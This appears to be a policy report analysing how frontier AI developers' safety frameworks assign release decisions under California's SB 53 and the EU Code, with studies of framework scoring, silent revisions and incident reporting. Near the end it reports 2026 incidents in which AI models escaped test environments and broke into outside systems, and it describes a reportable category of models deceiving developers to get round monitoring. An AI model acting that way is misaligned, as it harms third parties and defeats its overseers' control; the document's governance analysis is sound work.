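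### Who may overrule the decision

Overruling the responsible officer can mean reversing an approval or a refusal. Reversing a refusal is more worrying for safety, because someone then releases a model that the officer declined to release. None of the four companies' texts has a rule on either.

Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit and "board oversight", both part of its ordinary corporate governance. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance. OpenAI's boards see material updates to the framework. This oversight might eventually catch a bad decision, but none of these passages gives a board the right to vote on a particular model or requires managers to tell the board about a disputed model before launch. OpenAI's voluntary framework is more informative here too, since its April 2025 version lets the board reverse a decision by leadership.

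A chief executive can usually overrule a subordinate, and a board can usually overrule a chief executive, even if no written rule says so. A written rule is still useful because it could set conditions, such as a vote, a deadline or recorded reasons. Without such a rule, Meta's chief executive could reverse a refusal by the Chief AI Officer in a short conversation, and the report published with the model could still truthfully describe the Chief AI Officer's approval.

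Meta's arrangements for complaints have a related weakness. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, but every report ultimately reaches both of the officers who decide on releases, as well as the internal governance function. An employee who thought one of these officers had ignored the framework would therefore be reporting to that officer. The governance function might act on the report, but Meta doesn't describe what the function could do to the Chief AI Officer.

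### What the rules added to the earlier texts

The effect of the rules is easiest to judge at Microsoft, which published a change log. In 2025, Microsoft called its framework a first version that it expected to revise significantly. The 2026 log lists two new dangers (loss of control and harmful manipulation), a scope matched to the new laws, new timetables for updating the framework and repeating assessments, a definition of substantial fine-tuning, and other edits for clarity. No entry concerns who approves a model. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft's first version already delegated risk management to designated senior executives. The rules seem to have changed what those executives must consider and when, but not who makes the decisions.

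OpenAI's new document added the points that the two sets of rules most obviously called for: which legal entity is responsible where, what the Irish directors oversee, and how soon the company publishes changes. It also added a promise to justify release decisions in writing and to include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop being valid. This is useful because it makes staff write down in advance what would change their minds, but the document does not specify who must change course if those conditions occur.

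xAI's first SB 53 text had one further governance measure that is missing from the June text. Its risk owners were responsible for periodic audits of whether staff were following the framework. The loss may be modest, since the auditors were the same people who had to mitigate the risks, and they would partly have been checking their own work. Still, it was one of the few specific duties that xAI had given to anyone.

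It is harder to know what caused the changes at Meta. Meta wrote its earlier framework to fulfil the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed in May 2024. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that announced the replacement, describes the new framework as a more rigorous version that "strengthens how we make deployment decisions". Meta attributes the change to the growing ability of its models, and published the framework together with a safety report on Muse Spark, a new model. SB 53 is a plausible reason for the reports on internal use, which resemble the summaries the law requires, but a less plausible reason for naming two officers, because it does not require developers to name anyone. Other companies wrote vaguer text under the same law, so Meta's own choices probably explain much of the difference.

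### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Meta, Microsoft and xAI each adapted an existing voluntary framework to comply with the new rules as well. Anthropic wrote a second framework instead. In a December 2025 post, it said its Frontier Compliance Framework would meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

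The two documents cover different dangers. In its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes the compliance framework as covering cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its December description did not include manipulation, which Anthropic probably added because the Code requires signatories to assess it. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research in fields such as AI development.

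A single release could therefore fall under both documents. If a new model were unusually good at hacking, the compliance framework would apply most directly. If it could also do much of the work of Anthropic's researchers, the voluntary policy would apply as well. An outsider who wanted to know who could refuse the release would have to read both documents, which might differ on this.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* seems to be the better source on who has authority. The May 2025 version gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on governance and several on Risk Reports, including how the company selects external reviewers and what access they receive. Anthropic explains in its Transparency Hub that Risk Reports set out its "determinations about whether to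 continue AI development and deployment". It publishes them every three to six months and shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect members of its board, eventually a majority. The reports inform them of decisions they might dislike, and their power over the board gives them some way to respond, but not a vote on a release.

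Anthropic's descriptions of the compliance framework emphasise risk categories, tiered model testing, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. The framework presumably also covers internal governance, as SB 53 requires, but the company doesn't present this as a main feature. Employees also seem to work mainly from the voluntary policy. Anthropic calls it an "internal guidebook", and the company's anonymous reporting channel is specifically for possible violations of commitments under that policy.

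Changes to the voluntary policy are also easier to follow than changes to the compliance framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that Anthropic had published a marked-up comparison for every revision of the policy since version 2.2. The framework's changelog lists four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers without saved copies cannot check whether the passage on governance has changed.

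OpenAI gives similar reasons for having two documents. In the post introducing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current law, and the new document as applying the relevant parts to particular legal obligations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on the amount of computing power specified in a law.

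A company has good reasons to keep two sets of risk definitions. It may want to test a model that falls below a legal threshold, or study a danger that legislators have not considered, without fitting that work into statutory categories. These reasons do less to justify naming the decision-makers only in the voluntary text. A statement that leadership approves releases on the advice of a safety group describes an internal governance practice, which is one of the ten topics SB 53 requires developers to cover.

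SB 53 also gives companies a motive, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions, to leave rules about who decides out of their compliance frameworks. The penalty for breaking a framework does not cover departures from a separate voluntary policy. For example, a developer's voluntary policy might let its head of risk evaluation refuse a release, while its compliance framework refers only to review by senior staff. If the chief executive overrode a refusal after senior staff had reviewed the release, the company would still have kept to its framework. The state would have to argue that the voluntary policy was a false or misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which is harder because the policy may have been accurate when it was published. If the framework had contained the same rule, the override would have been a plain breach.

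OpenAI's reference to its voluntary framework complicates this argument. A prosecutor could claim that OpenAI made that appendix part of its SB 53 framework by sending readers there for details of its deployment governance. OpenAI could reply that it describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, separate from its legal obligations. The reply has some force, but a company can't easily claim that a document is unrelated to the statute after pointing to it to address a statutory topic.

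One argument for separate documents is that if every promise carried a possible fine, lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones, and the public would lose information it now has. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. Keeping two documents gives that protection to Anthropic's minimum commitments and leaves the company free to change the rest.

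Having a single framework doesn't guarantee a clearer answer about who decides, though. Meta and Microsoft each name their approvers in their only framework, where the commitment is hardest to avoid. xAI also has a single framework, but it names no approver.

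## What content studies find about specificity and revision

A close reading of a few frameworks shows who has authority on paper in the current versions, but not whether companies took their wording from a shared source, how they compare with the rest of the industry, or how long a sentence naming a decision-maker is likely to last. Researchers who compared frameworks across companies and over time found that clear governance clauses were scattered among many developers, and that companies seldom give a full account of their changes.

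### A template anyone may copy

If frameworks sound alike, companies may have copied the law or a model document. The obvious candidate for a model is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer. METR drew mainly on the Code, and also on SB 53 and its own survey of existing policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Notes in the November 2025 version show which passages come from the Code, SB 53 or elsewhere. METR released the text into the public domain, so companies can copy it word for word. But METR does not recommend the text, warning that it may not fully comply with the rules and saying it does not believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels.

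The passage on defining responsibilities follows the Code's four categories. Some job titles are in brackets for the company to replace with its own.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in METR's text | Details METR added |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Meets at least quarterly; members have expertise in risk and take serious concerns to the full board without going through the chief executive |
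| Ownership | The "[Head of Research/Product]" | None of substance |
| Support and monitoring | The Chief Risk Officer "[or VP of Safety & Security]" | An explicit statement that this executive should not also own the risk |
| Assurance | The Head of Internal Audit "[or other relevant party]" | May interview researchers and attend meetings; outside experts examine the company at least quarterly, and staff may comment anonymously on their report |

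According to METR's notes, the quarterly meetings and the expertise come from rating criteria by SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and her colleagues did their study. The route around the chief executive comes from a paper on applying banks' "three lines of defence" to AI.

A company that copied this passage and filled in the brackets would tell readers more about its risk roles than OpenAI or xAI does. Readers still could not tell who can refuse a release, because the passage, like Measure 8.1, has no rule for a disagreement between the Chief Risk Officer and the Head of Research. The committee's members and the head of audit have a direct route to the board, but the Chief Risk Officer has no explicit route even to the committee. Yet the Chief Risk Officer would probably be among the first to learn that a safeguard had failed.

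It is hard to tell from shared vocabulary whether a company used the template. METR took its four categories from the Code, so a developer that writes about "risk owners" may have read either the template or the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares developers' frameworks with the Code's measures, summarizes Measure 8.1 in one sentence that contains all four terms, so a drafter could also have taken them from a summary.

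The details METR added are a better test because they are not in the law. None of them seems to appear in the governance passages that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published. The passages do echo the legal texts in several places, including xAI's sentences on internal use and on when it will proceed with a model. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework repeats SB 53's wording on publishing changes almost verbatim.

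The companies therefore seem to have worked from the legal texts, and METR's passage seems to have had little influence on who they name. This conclusion is tentative because no published study appears to have compared the documents systematically, and signatories may have adopted METR's details in the fuller frameworks they send to the AI Office.

### How twelve voluntary frameworks scored

In a study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The study gives a baseline for what developers wrote about governance before the rules took full effect.

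A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 25 if it gave few details, 50 if it had a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 if it gave substantial detail. Scores of 10, 90 and 100 were used for the extremes. Discretionary promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones such as "we will". The four headings have equal weight, so Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent average about 34, the highest overall score. The Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, 8 per cent, and the median was 18.

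Scores for governance alone ranged from 7 per cent for Cohere to 49 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 20 per cent. Eight of the governance criteria relate most directly to who decides on safety.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each risk | Microsoft 75% | Seven at 10% or below |
| A management committee on risk | G42 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the rest 0% |
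| A protocol for go or no-go decisions | Six companies at 75% | xAI and Cohere at 10% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Eight at 0% |
| A function that can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Seven at 0% |
| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75% | Four at 10% |
| A board committee on risk | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Nine at 10% or below |

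Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing clause on every criterion. The ceiling for governance was 75 per cent, 55 points above the median, which was the widest gap under any heading. Companies could not easily blame a lack of examples, since a competitor had usually already written a better clause. The ceiling for analysing risks was only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do parts of that work well.

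Some of the best governance clauses came from companies outside the leading developers. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. This commitment may be easier for G42 to make than for OpenAI, because a company with less capable models is less likely to have to act on it. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so it isn't surprising that the framework does well on SaferAI's criteria.

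A company's total score is a poor guide to who makes its safety decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored only 10 per cent overall, but it gave one of the clearest answers. Its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decision. Meta's framework scored 15 per cent on governance and 75 per cent on its protocol for go or no-go decisions. The scores on separate criteria, and the quotations that Stelling and colleagues supply with each one, show more clearly who can stop a model.

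A company can score high on a criterion even when the body or review being scored has limited power. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations leadership may reject. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its promise of a yearly outside review, which covers only whether the company followed its procedures. An outside reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had signed an approval without asking whether they had good reason to.

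The scores involve a good deal of judgment. One researcher scored all the governance criteria first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers then revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so their agreement does not independently confirm the results. The scores also reflect only whether a company described a practice, so a committee of the chief executive's closest allies could score as high as an independent one.

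The scores also do not measure what SB 53 or the Code achieved, because Stelling and colleagues assessed voluntary texts. For Anthropic, they used version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published its compliance framework during the study, but the researchers kept to the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Meta has since replaced the framework that scored 15 per cent with one that names two officers, and the new text would presumably score higher. A second round of scoring would show whether the rules had raised the median, but each score would apply only until the company's next revision.

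### How often companies announce what they changed

Zhu's *Silent Revision*, from September 2026, measures those revisions. It covers every public version Zhu could retrieve from the same twelve developers, in 43 framework files and 9 related documents such as Anthropic's compliance framework. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced twelve revisions in detail, comparing each version with the next.

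The unit of analysis is the commitment, any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. A plain description such as "we test every model before release" counts as a strong commitment. Zhu compared each version with the next and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment, and whether it had added new ones. "Relocated" means the commitment survives only in a related document or in a non-binding section. A change was material if it affected the commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording with the same force did not count.

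Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would have learned of each material change. There were three possible answers:

- *Announced.* Meta's older framework told staff not to release a model rated "high", and its 2026 text allows release with sufficient safeguards. Meta's changelog lists this change and its direction.
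- *Partly announced.* Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog refers only to "adjusting" the schedule.
- *Silent.* OpenAI's first framework promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers the difference.

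The strict silent revision rate is the share of material changes that were silent or only partly announced, and the lenient rate is the share that were silent. Microsoft made 21 material changes, of which 13 were silent and 5 were partly announced, so its strict rate was 86 per cent (18/21) and its lenient rate was 62 per cent (13/21). Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company.

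| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
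| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Companies partly announced about a third of all material changes, which accounts for the gap between 64 and 30 per cent. In these cases, a reader learned the general area of the change but had to compare the two texts to find the change itself.

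Microsoft fully announced only 3 of 21 material changes in its changelog. The changelog has no entry about who approves a model, but that is weak evidence that approval did not change. The only safe way to check is to compare the two versions.

Longer accounts did not seem to help much. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words and still left 58 of 86 changes wholly or partly unannounced. The strict rate fell somewhat more consistently as companies listed more separate items in their accounts, though eight revisions are too few to measure the relationship well.

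Among commitments that already existed, 75 per cent of the material changes (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This figure counts changes and does not measure how much weaker the frameworks became. Companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 text. With these additions included, the 230 changes make up a little under half of the total. Commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another were counted as weakened, but excluding them lowers the 75 per cent figure only to 70 per cent.

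Companies mentioned weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when a commitment had become weaker. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of the weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of the strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the shares were 33 and 30 per cent.

### Before and after SB 53

The strict rate of silence did not fall after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and required companies to publish a justification within thirty days. It was 60 per cent for the three revisions that companies published before that date and 67 per cent for the five they published afterwards. The share of weakenings fell slightly, from 78 to 72 per cent.

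This comparison is a weak test of the law. The two groups contain different companies, and Anthropic's version 3.0 is a revision of its voluntary policy, which the thirty-day duty does not cover. The law may not apply to Naver at all. Without the Anthropic and Naver revisions, the later rate is still about 66 per cent, but it is based on only three companies. The law was also unlikely to reduce the rate much, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the changes.

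xAI does not appear in the rates because Zhu found no account of any kind for its four revisions. The largest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes and weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments. xAI was by then subject to SB 53's duty to justify material changes. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate for the whole data set would rise from 64 to about 71 per cent. A company can therefore stay out of this statistic by explaining nothing.

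### Changes in who decides

Zhu's category for governance and oversight contains 86 material changes, 67 of them in revisions that came with an account of the changes. On the strict reading, companies did not fully announce about 52 of these 67 (78 per cent), compared with about 200 of the 325 changes outside governance that also came with an account (62 per cent). On the lenient reading, the rates were 36 per cent for governance and about 29 per cent for the rest.

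Governance had the highest strict rate of the nine categories, ahead of testing methods, which had 72 per cent. But Zhu ran no statistical test between categories and sensibly drew no conclusion from the differences. Some category will always come out highest, and the 67 changes are not independent, because a single terse changelog can leave a whole group of them unannounced. The governance category also includes matters such as how often a company reviews its framework, which have little to do with who can stop a model.

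The change to Google DeepMind's councils is more informative than the rate. Version 2.0 of its framework named the "Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council", the "Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council" and the "Google Trust & Compliance Council", joined by "and/or". An outsider could not tell which of the three would handle a particular model, but could have asked Google who sat on them and whether they had met. Version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function", which names no specific body that an outsider could ask about. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for this, and Zhu classes it as a weakening. Google DeepMind published an 863-word announcement with version 3.0, but Zhu counted none of that revision's 17 weakenings as fully announced.

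Decision-making authority can also shift in passages that do not appear to be about governance. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying deployment if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 2.0 replaced this automatic stop with a requirement to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classified the change under the consequences of test results and found no mention of it in Anthropic's account of the revision.

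Similarly, version 2.2 let the Responsible Scaling Officer order a comprehensive assessment of a model at their own discretion. Version 3.0 has no such provision, though the officer may still be able to demand an assessment in practice. Anthropic replaced the triggers for an assessment with a regular schedule of Risk Reports, and announced the schedule without stating that it had dropped the main trigger, a fourfold increase in effective computing power. If other companies' revisions contain similar cases, the governance category misses some of the changes that matter most for who decides on safety.

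Outsiders sometimes cannot compare versions, because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework. The changelog entries for the March, June and July 2026 revisions cover risk tiers, thresholds and terminology, but not governance. The changelog may well be complete, but other companies' changelogs left out so much that readers have little reason to assume it is.

### How far to trust the measurements

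Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Language models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu decided the disputed cases while knowing the hypothesis. Zhu reports the models' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two models that had not taken part in the first pass agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material, with alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, their alphas were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

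The disagreements were mostly about the line between "announced" and "partly announced", while Zhu's own revisions of the codes mainly affected the line between "partly announced" and "silent". After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. The claim that companies do not fully announce most material changes is therefore fairly robust, but the number of changes they do not announce at all depends heavily on how the coder reads vague changelog entries.

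The rates also depend on the unit of counting. Splitting one sentence into three commitments can count what a reader would see as one silent change as three. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

All the coding models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own two revisions. Nothing suggests that the coding was biased towards Anthropic, but a check by human coders would be more useful here than a check by another model. Zhu has published the texts, codes and instructions so that others can run this check. We also cannot tell whether 64 per cent is unusually high without similar figures for other regulated documents.

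Zhu does not claim that companies conceal changes on purpose. In her study of the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how specialisation prevents any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. On this account, the people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and overlook the rest. Zhu thinks the uneven treatment of weakenings fits decoupling better, since an organisation that maintains a display for outsiders would describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because the unevenness depends on the distinction that coders found hardest to make.

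### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that SB 53 and the Code should require companies to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. At present, a company can satisfy either set of rules by summarizing its changes as a few general themes. A list would have to include the entry "removed the names of three councils".

Publishing a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion would meet the duty almost automatically. Anthropic already does this for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. To test the method, Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which materially changed 5 of 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five changes, while Anthropic's two written accounts omitted all or part of two of them. But the copy did not show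 which edits mattered or the direction of those two changes. In a long revision, a reader could easily miss one important deletion among hundreds of trivial ones, so a marked-up copy and a list would work better together.

METR shows that such a list is practical. Its changelog for the August 2025 version of its example framework has entries such as "Removed red-teaming" and "Reduced public transparency requirements", and links to a line-by-line comparison. METR had little to lose by being frank, because the reductions followed changes in the final Code. A developer would have to admit weakening its own promises, and its lawyers might dispute whether a change was material or a weakening at all.

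Under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, a list of changes that left out the removal of a safety officer's veto would be riskier to publish than a general claim to have "refined our processes".

The listing duty could also discourage detail. A company that names its release committee would have to report every change in that committee, while one that refers to "senior personnel" would have nothing to report. SB 53's penalties already create this incentive, and the duty would strengthen it slightly. Requiring companies to name at least the office that approves a release would counter it, because they could not then avoid listing changes by being vague.

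To be useful, the duty would need to cover more than the current framework. Anthropic and OpenAI keep most of their detail on who decides in voluntary policies, which SB 53's rule on revisions does not cover. Commitments can also move between documents. Anthropic transferred some of its promises about security audits to its compliance framework without connecting the two in its announcement. Companies would also have to keep old versions online and change the version label whenever they change the text. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from the scope of its framework, which then no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

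The AI Office could compare versions without any new rule, since signatories already send it every update. It could then ask a company why a newer version no longer names an officer. In California, anyone with saved copies can make the same comparison, but developers have no duty to answer questions about it.

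## What developers report to governments, and how much becomes public

Researchers can compare the frameworks that companies publish, but companies give governments the documents most likely to describe particular decisions in confidence, and the public sees very little of them. In California, OES receives summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally, and reports of serious incidents. In the EU, the AI Office receives full frameworks, a report on each model, incident reports and answers to the Commission's questions. Incident reports could reveal a good deal about who actually holds authority, because someone had to decide quickly whether to stop a test, cut off a model or tell the board. But neither set of rules clearly requires a company to name the person who decided.

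### Summaries of internal use

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. The act sets no minimum contents for the summary, so a company could write, "We assessed internal use this quarter under section 4 of our framework and judged the risk to be low." A more informative summary would report that the head of security cut off access to a model on 3 May and that the Release Committee restored it six days later. The company has less reason to be vague in the summary than in its framework because the summary describes past events and doesn't bind its future conduct, unless the facts show that it broke the framework.

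Developers file the summaries through a confidential portal, described on the Cal OES Cybersecurity Integration Center's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". The act lets OES or the attorney general share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. OES's required annual report doesn't cover the summaries either, so a few OES employees may be the only people outside the company who ever read them.

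Three months is also a long time given how fast AI companies work. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. They note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If a developer filed a summary on 31 March, gave its staff a new model on 5 April and released it on 17 May, OES might first read about the internal use on 30 June, more than six weeks after customers got the model.

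### Reports of critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents. The act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
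- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. OES's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. The form does not have to cover who approved the activity, who noticed the problem or who ended it. A company could volunteer this information, but the act gives OES no express power to demand it.

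If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be OES. The act is unclear on whether the developer must also report to OES, though the 15-day duty probably still applies.

OES might also stop receiving some reports. It may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and developers that follow the federal rule then comply with the state's, even if the federal rule does not require them to report to California.

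Members of the public may report incidents through the same portal, but OES only has to review the reports that come from developers.

### What Californians may learn

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. SB 53 permits OES to share incident reports with legislators and the governor but does not require it to, and OES must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) overstated this provision shortly before the law took effect, reporting that legislators and the governor would receive the reports, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets.

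The public's main chance of learning about incidents is a yearly OES report containing anonymised and combined information about those it has reviewed. From 1 January 2027, OES must send this report to the Legislature and the governor each year, but the act doesn't expressly require OES to publish it.

Anonymising incidents will be difficult because SB 53 covers so few companies. If OES reviewed one incident in a year and described it in any detail, most people who follow the industry could guess the developer. To prevent this, OES might publish little more than a count. Even a full description would not identify the committee that handled the incident unless the company's report had mentioned it.

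### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office is better placed to learn who decides. A signatory must set out in its framework how it allocates responsibility, and explain in its report on each model how it decided to proceed. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the model report must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report therefore covers both internal use and the decision to release, while California's rules do not bring the two together in one document.

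The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to include the measures they have taken in response. The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, depending on severity. A report might name the person who ordered a measure, but it could also describe the measure without doing so, as in "we suspended the evaluation."

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request information from developers itself. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered models' safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some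 of the most advanced models. A separate set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

These requests are binding. Each must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline, and must warn that the company may be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office can demand any documents needed to show compliance with Article 55, so it could ask who may refuse a release and request the minutes of a disputed decision. In other industries, narrow questions like these led companies to give more specific answers. The subjects listed for August do not include how companies allocate responsibility, but a question about security or monitoring could lead to that subject.

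When the AI Office questions one developer, the others may not learn what it asked. After the SEC criticised an industry leader, other American companies rewrote their risk sections, partly because the SEC publishes its letters. A pointed question sent privately to one AI developer would improve that developer's answer but probably not those of other developers.

| Filing | Who sees it | When | Would it name a decision-maker? |
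|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary (SB 53) | OES staff who need to know | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Only if the developer chooses |
| Incident report (SB 53) | OES, which may pass it to the Legislature, the governor and other agencies | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours to an authority if life is at risk | Not required |
| Yearly incident report (SB 53) | The Legislature and the governor | From 1 January 2027 | No |
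| Framework (the Code) | AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation | Yes, for responsibilities, but not necessarily for refusing a release |
| Model report (the Code) | AI Office; the public may get a summary | With each new model | Possibly, in the account of the decision to proceed |
| Serious incident report (AI Act and the Code) | AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Possibly, in the measures taken |
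| Answer to a request for information (AI Act) | AI Office | By the deadline in the request | If the AI Office asks |

### The incidents of 2026

Incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 tested these rules. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, outside researchers reported that earlier in the year, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had turned a German website for software developers into a message board, and that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

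These events seem to be what an incident reporting system is for, since advanced models acted on outside systems without permission, before or apart from any public release. But the two sets of rules treated them very differently.

| Incident | California | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Below the reporting threshold, according to the state | Reported |
| Anthropic's models and three companies | Not covered | Anthropic informed the Commission; unclear whether it filed a formal report |
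| OpenAI's agents and the German website | Not covered | Not reported, according to Euractiv; another account suggests that it was |
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | No ruling known; the same threshold applies | No formal report by 18 September |

Pho (2026) reports the state's view of the Hugging Face incident in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Pho adds that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic incidents, the German website or a case in which Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to another organisation. The public therefore knows of several incidents that California's first yearly report may not mention.

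The public broadcaster KQED gives two reasons why the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law. The first is that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This is almost right, and it rules out three of the four kinds of reportable incident, since nobody appears to have been hurt and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. The second, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, is less convincing. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind, and only where the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer, which is not obviously true of a test of hacking skills.

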